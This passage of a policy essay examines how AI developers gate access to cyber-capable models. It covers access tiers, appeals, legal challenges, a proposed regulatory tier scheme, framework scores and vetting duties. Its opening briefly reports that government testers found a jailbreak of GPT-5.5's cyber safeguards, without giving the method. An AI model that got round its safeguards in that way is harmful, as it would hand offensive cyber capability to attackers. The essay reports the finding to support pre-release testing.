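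This delay may also harm American users. The institute's testers found the jailbreak of GPT‑5.5's cyber safeguards. If they see a model only after release, attackers may find the next such weakness first.

According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards*, independent researchers, including bug bounty hunters and open-source maintainers, can apply for Defense Access but not for the tiers above it. A reasonable argument for reserving those tiers for organisations is that an organisation has a registration, a reputation and staff who might notice a colleague's misuse. But the rule depends on how somebody is employed, and an experienced freelancer may pose less risk than a new employee of a large firm.

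A small testing firm without a credential of its own can't get Red Team Access in its first year. After that, it still has to spend money on certificates and time on paperwork that a large competitor already has. If it loses work because it lacks the model, it will also find it harder to collect the client documents it needs for its application, so firms admitted early can increase their advantage over those still waiting.

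Maintainers without credentials can still benefit from the free scans, which give them findings without giving them the model. Anthropic doesn't need to judge whether a volunteer in another country would misuse Mythos if the volunteer receives only a report on their own project. The service is opt-in, so it should reach people who want the reports, unlike some earlier scans that overloaded maintainers. But maintainers depend on Anthropic's choices. They can't ask follow-up questions that the scanner wasn't built to answer, and Anthropic decides how long the service stays free.

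### What a rejected applicant can do

Most rejected applicants can only reapply to the company that turned them down. A second application doesn't help much if the first reviewer misjudged the evidence or applied a rule unfairly.

Companies have some reason to keep explanations short, because telling a criminal exactly which document looked forged would help them make a better forgery. Anthropic could still tell each applicant whether the problem was identity, evidence of work or the risk of the planned use, and have someone who wasn't involved in the original decision review disputed cases. Apple's appeals process is not especially independent, but Apple publishes how many developers appealed and how many accounts it restored. Neither AI company appears to publish comparable figures for its access tiers.

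In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR gives individuals, but not companies, a right to contest decisions that software makes alone, if the effects are legal or similarly significant. A freelance researcher who fails an automated identity check could try to use this right, but would have to show that losing access to a tier has such an effect.

Refusals that involve the US government are harder still to challenge. People can usually challenge a federal agency's decisions in court, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts actions taken under it from the statute that normally governs such lawsuits. If officials only advise the company and it then refuses access, there may be no government decision to challenge, and the applicant may not learn who objected.

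The government can also have its own dispute with a developer. By June, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic had sued. O'Brien doesn't report that this affected the directive, and the Commerce Secretary wrote to Anthropic that its work had "yielded significant progress". But a customer who loses access to a model during such a dispute needs some assurance that it was restricted because it was dangerous. Published criteria and a right of appeal would provide more assurance than a letter between the government and the developer.

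### Proposals for public rules

Toh and Jain want outside bodies to set access rules. They propose three tiers based on an AI system's capabilities and purpose.

| Tier | Use | Who gets access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI for Learning | Teaching and training | Anyone, including anonymous users | Open |
| 2, AI for Exploration | Research, development and business | Registered users, with stricter checks for more capable systems | Open or gated |
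| 3, Full-Scale Frontier AI | The most capable and consequential work | Vetted organisations, with records of use | Not available for download |

A regulator would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the dangers of its field, and its declared use and safety record. The highest rating would decide the tier. For example, a moderately capable research assistant would normally belong in Tier 2, but permission to act for long periods with control over outside accounts would push it towards Tier 3. Describing a system as educational couldn't lower its tier.

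Toh and Jain consider three ways to assign tiers. Developers can do it themselves, which is fast but lacks independent checks. Lawmakers can set thresholds, which carry authority but are slow to write and too coarse. Toh and Jain recommend the third, independent evaluators such as national AI safety institutes, working to shared international standards. This would remove the conflict of interest when a developer ranks its own customers. However, the UK institute's experience in September shows that an evaluator without legal powers depends on others to hand over the model.

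The proposal is also much stricter than current practice if taken literally. Fable 5.2, which is open to the public, shares its underlying model with the restricted Mythos 5.2. If a regulator placed that model in Tier 3, ordinary people might lose access to a system they already use for letters and homework. To avoid this, the regulator would have to rate each version with its safeguards included, which means judging how well those safeguards work, as Anthropic must.

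A less ambitious approach is to hold developers to rules they write themselves. Many publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The scores reflect what companies put in writing, so their actual practice could be better or worse.

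The headline results don't score access controls separately. The closest category, risk treatment, covers both safeguards against misuse and security against theft, and its median score was 21%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Most used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions, and it was unclear who had the final say. Under a framework worded this loosely, a rejected applicant or other outsider could rarely show that a company had broken its own admission rules.

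### Is there a legal duty to vet users?

Neither the EU nor the United States appears to impose a general duty on developers to check who uses a powerful model. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to manage those risks. They can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, under which they supply a safety framework to the EU's AI Office. The Code mentions limiting API access to vetted users, but only as one possible safeguard.

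California's SB‑53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. This could make a promise to vet users enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to keep the promise vague. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

At the federal level, the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, but this covered rented computing power, not the use of a finished model. The June directive came closer to requiring vetting, because a developer can't exclude foreign nationals without checking nationality. However, it applied to two named models from one company for a few weeks, and it would not have helped Anthropic determine whether an American applicant was a defender or a thief.
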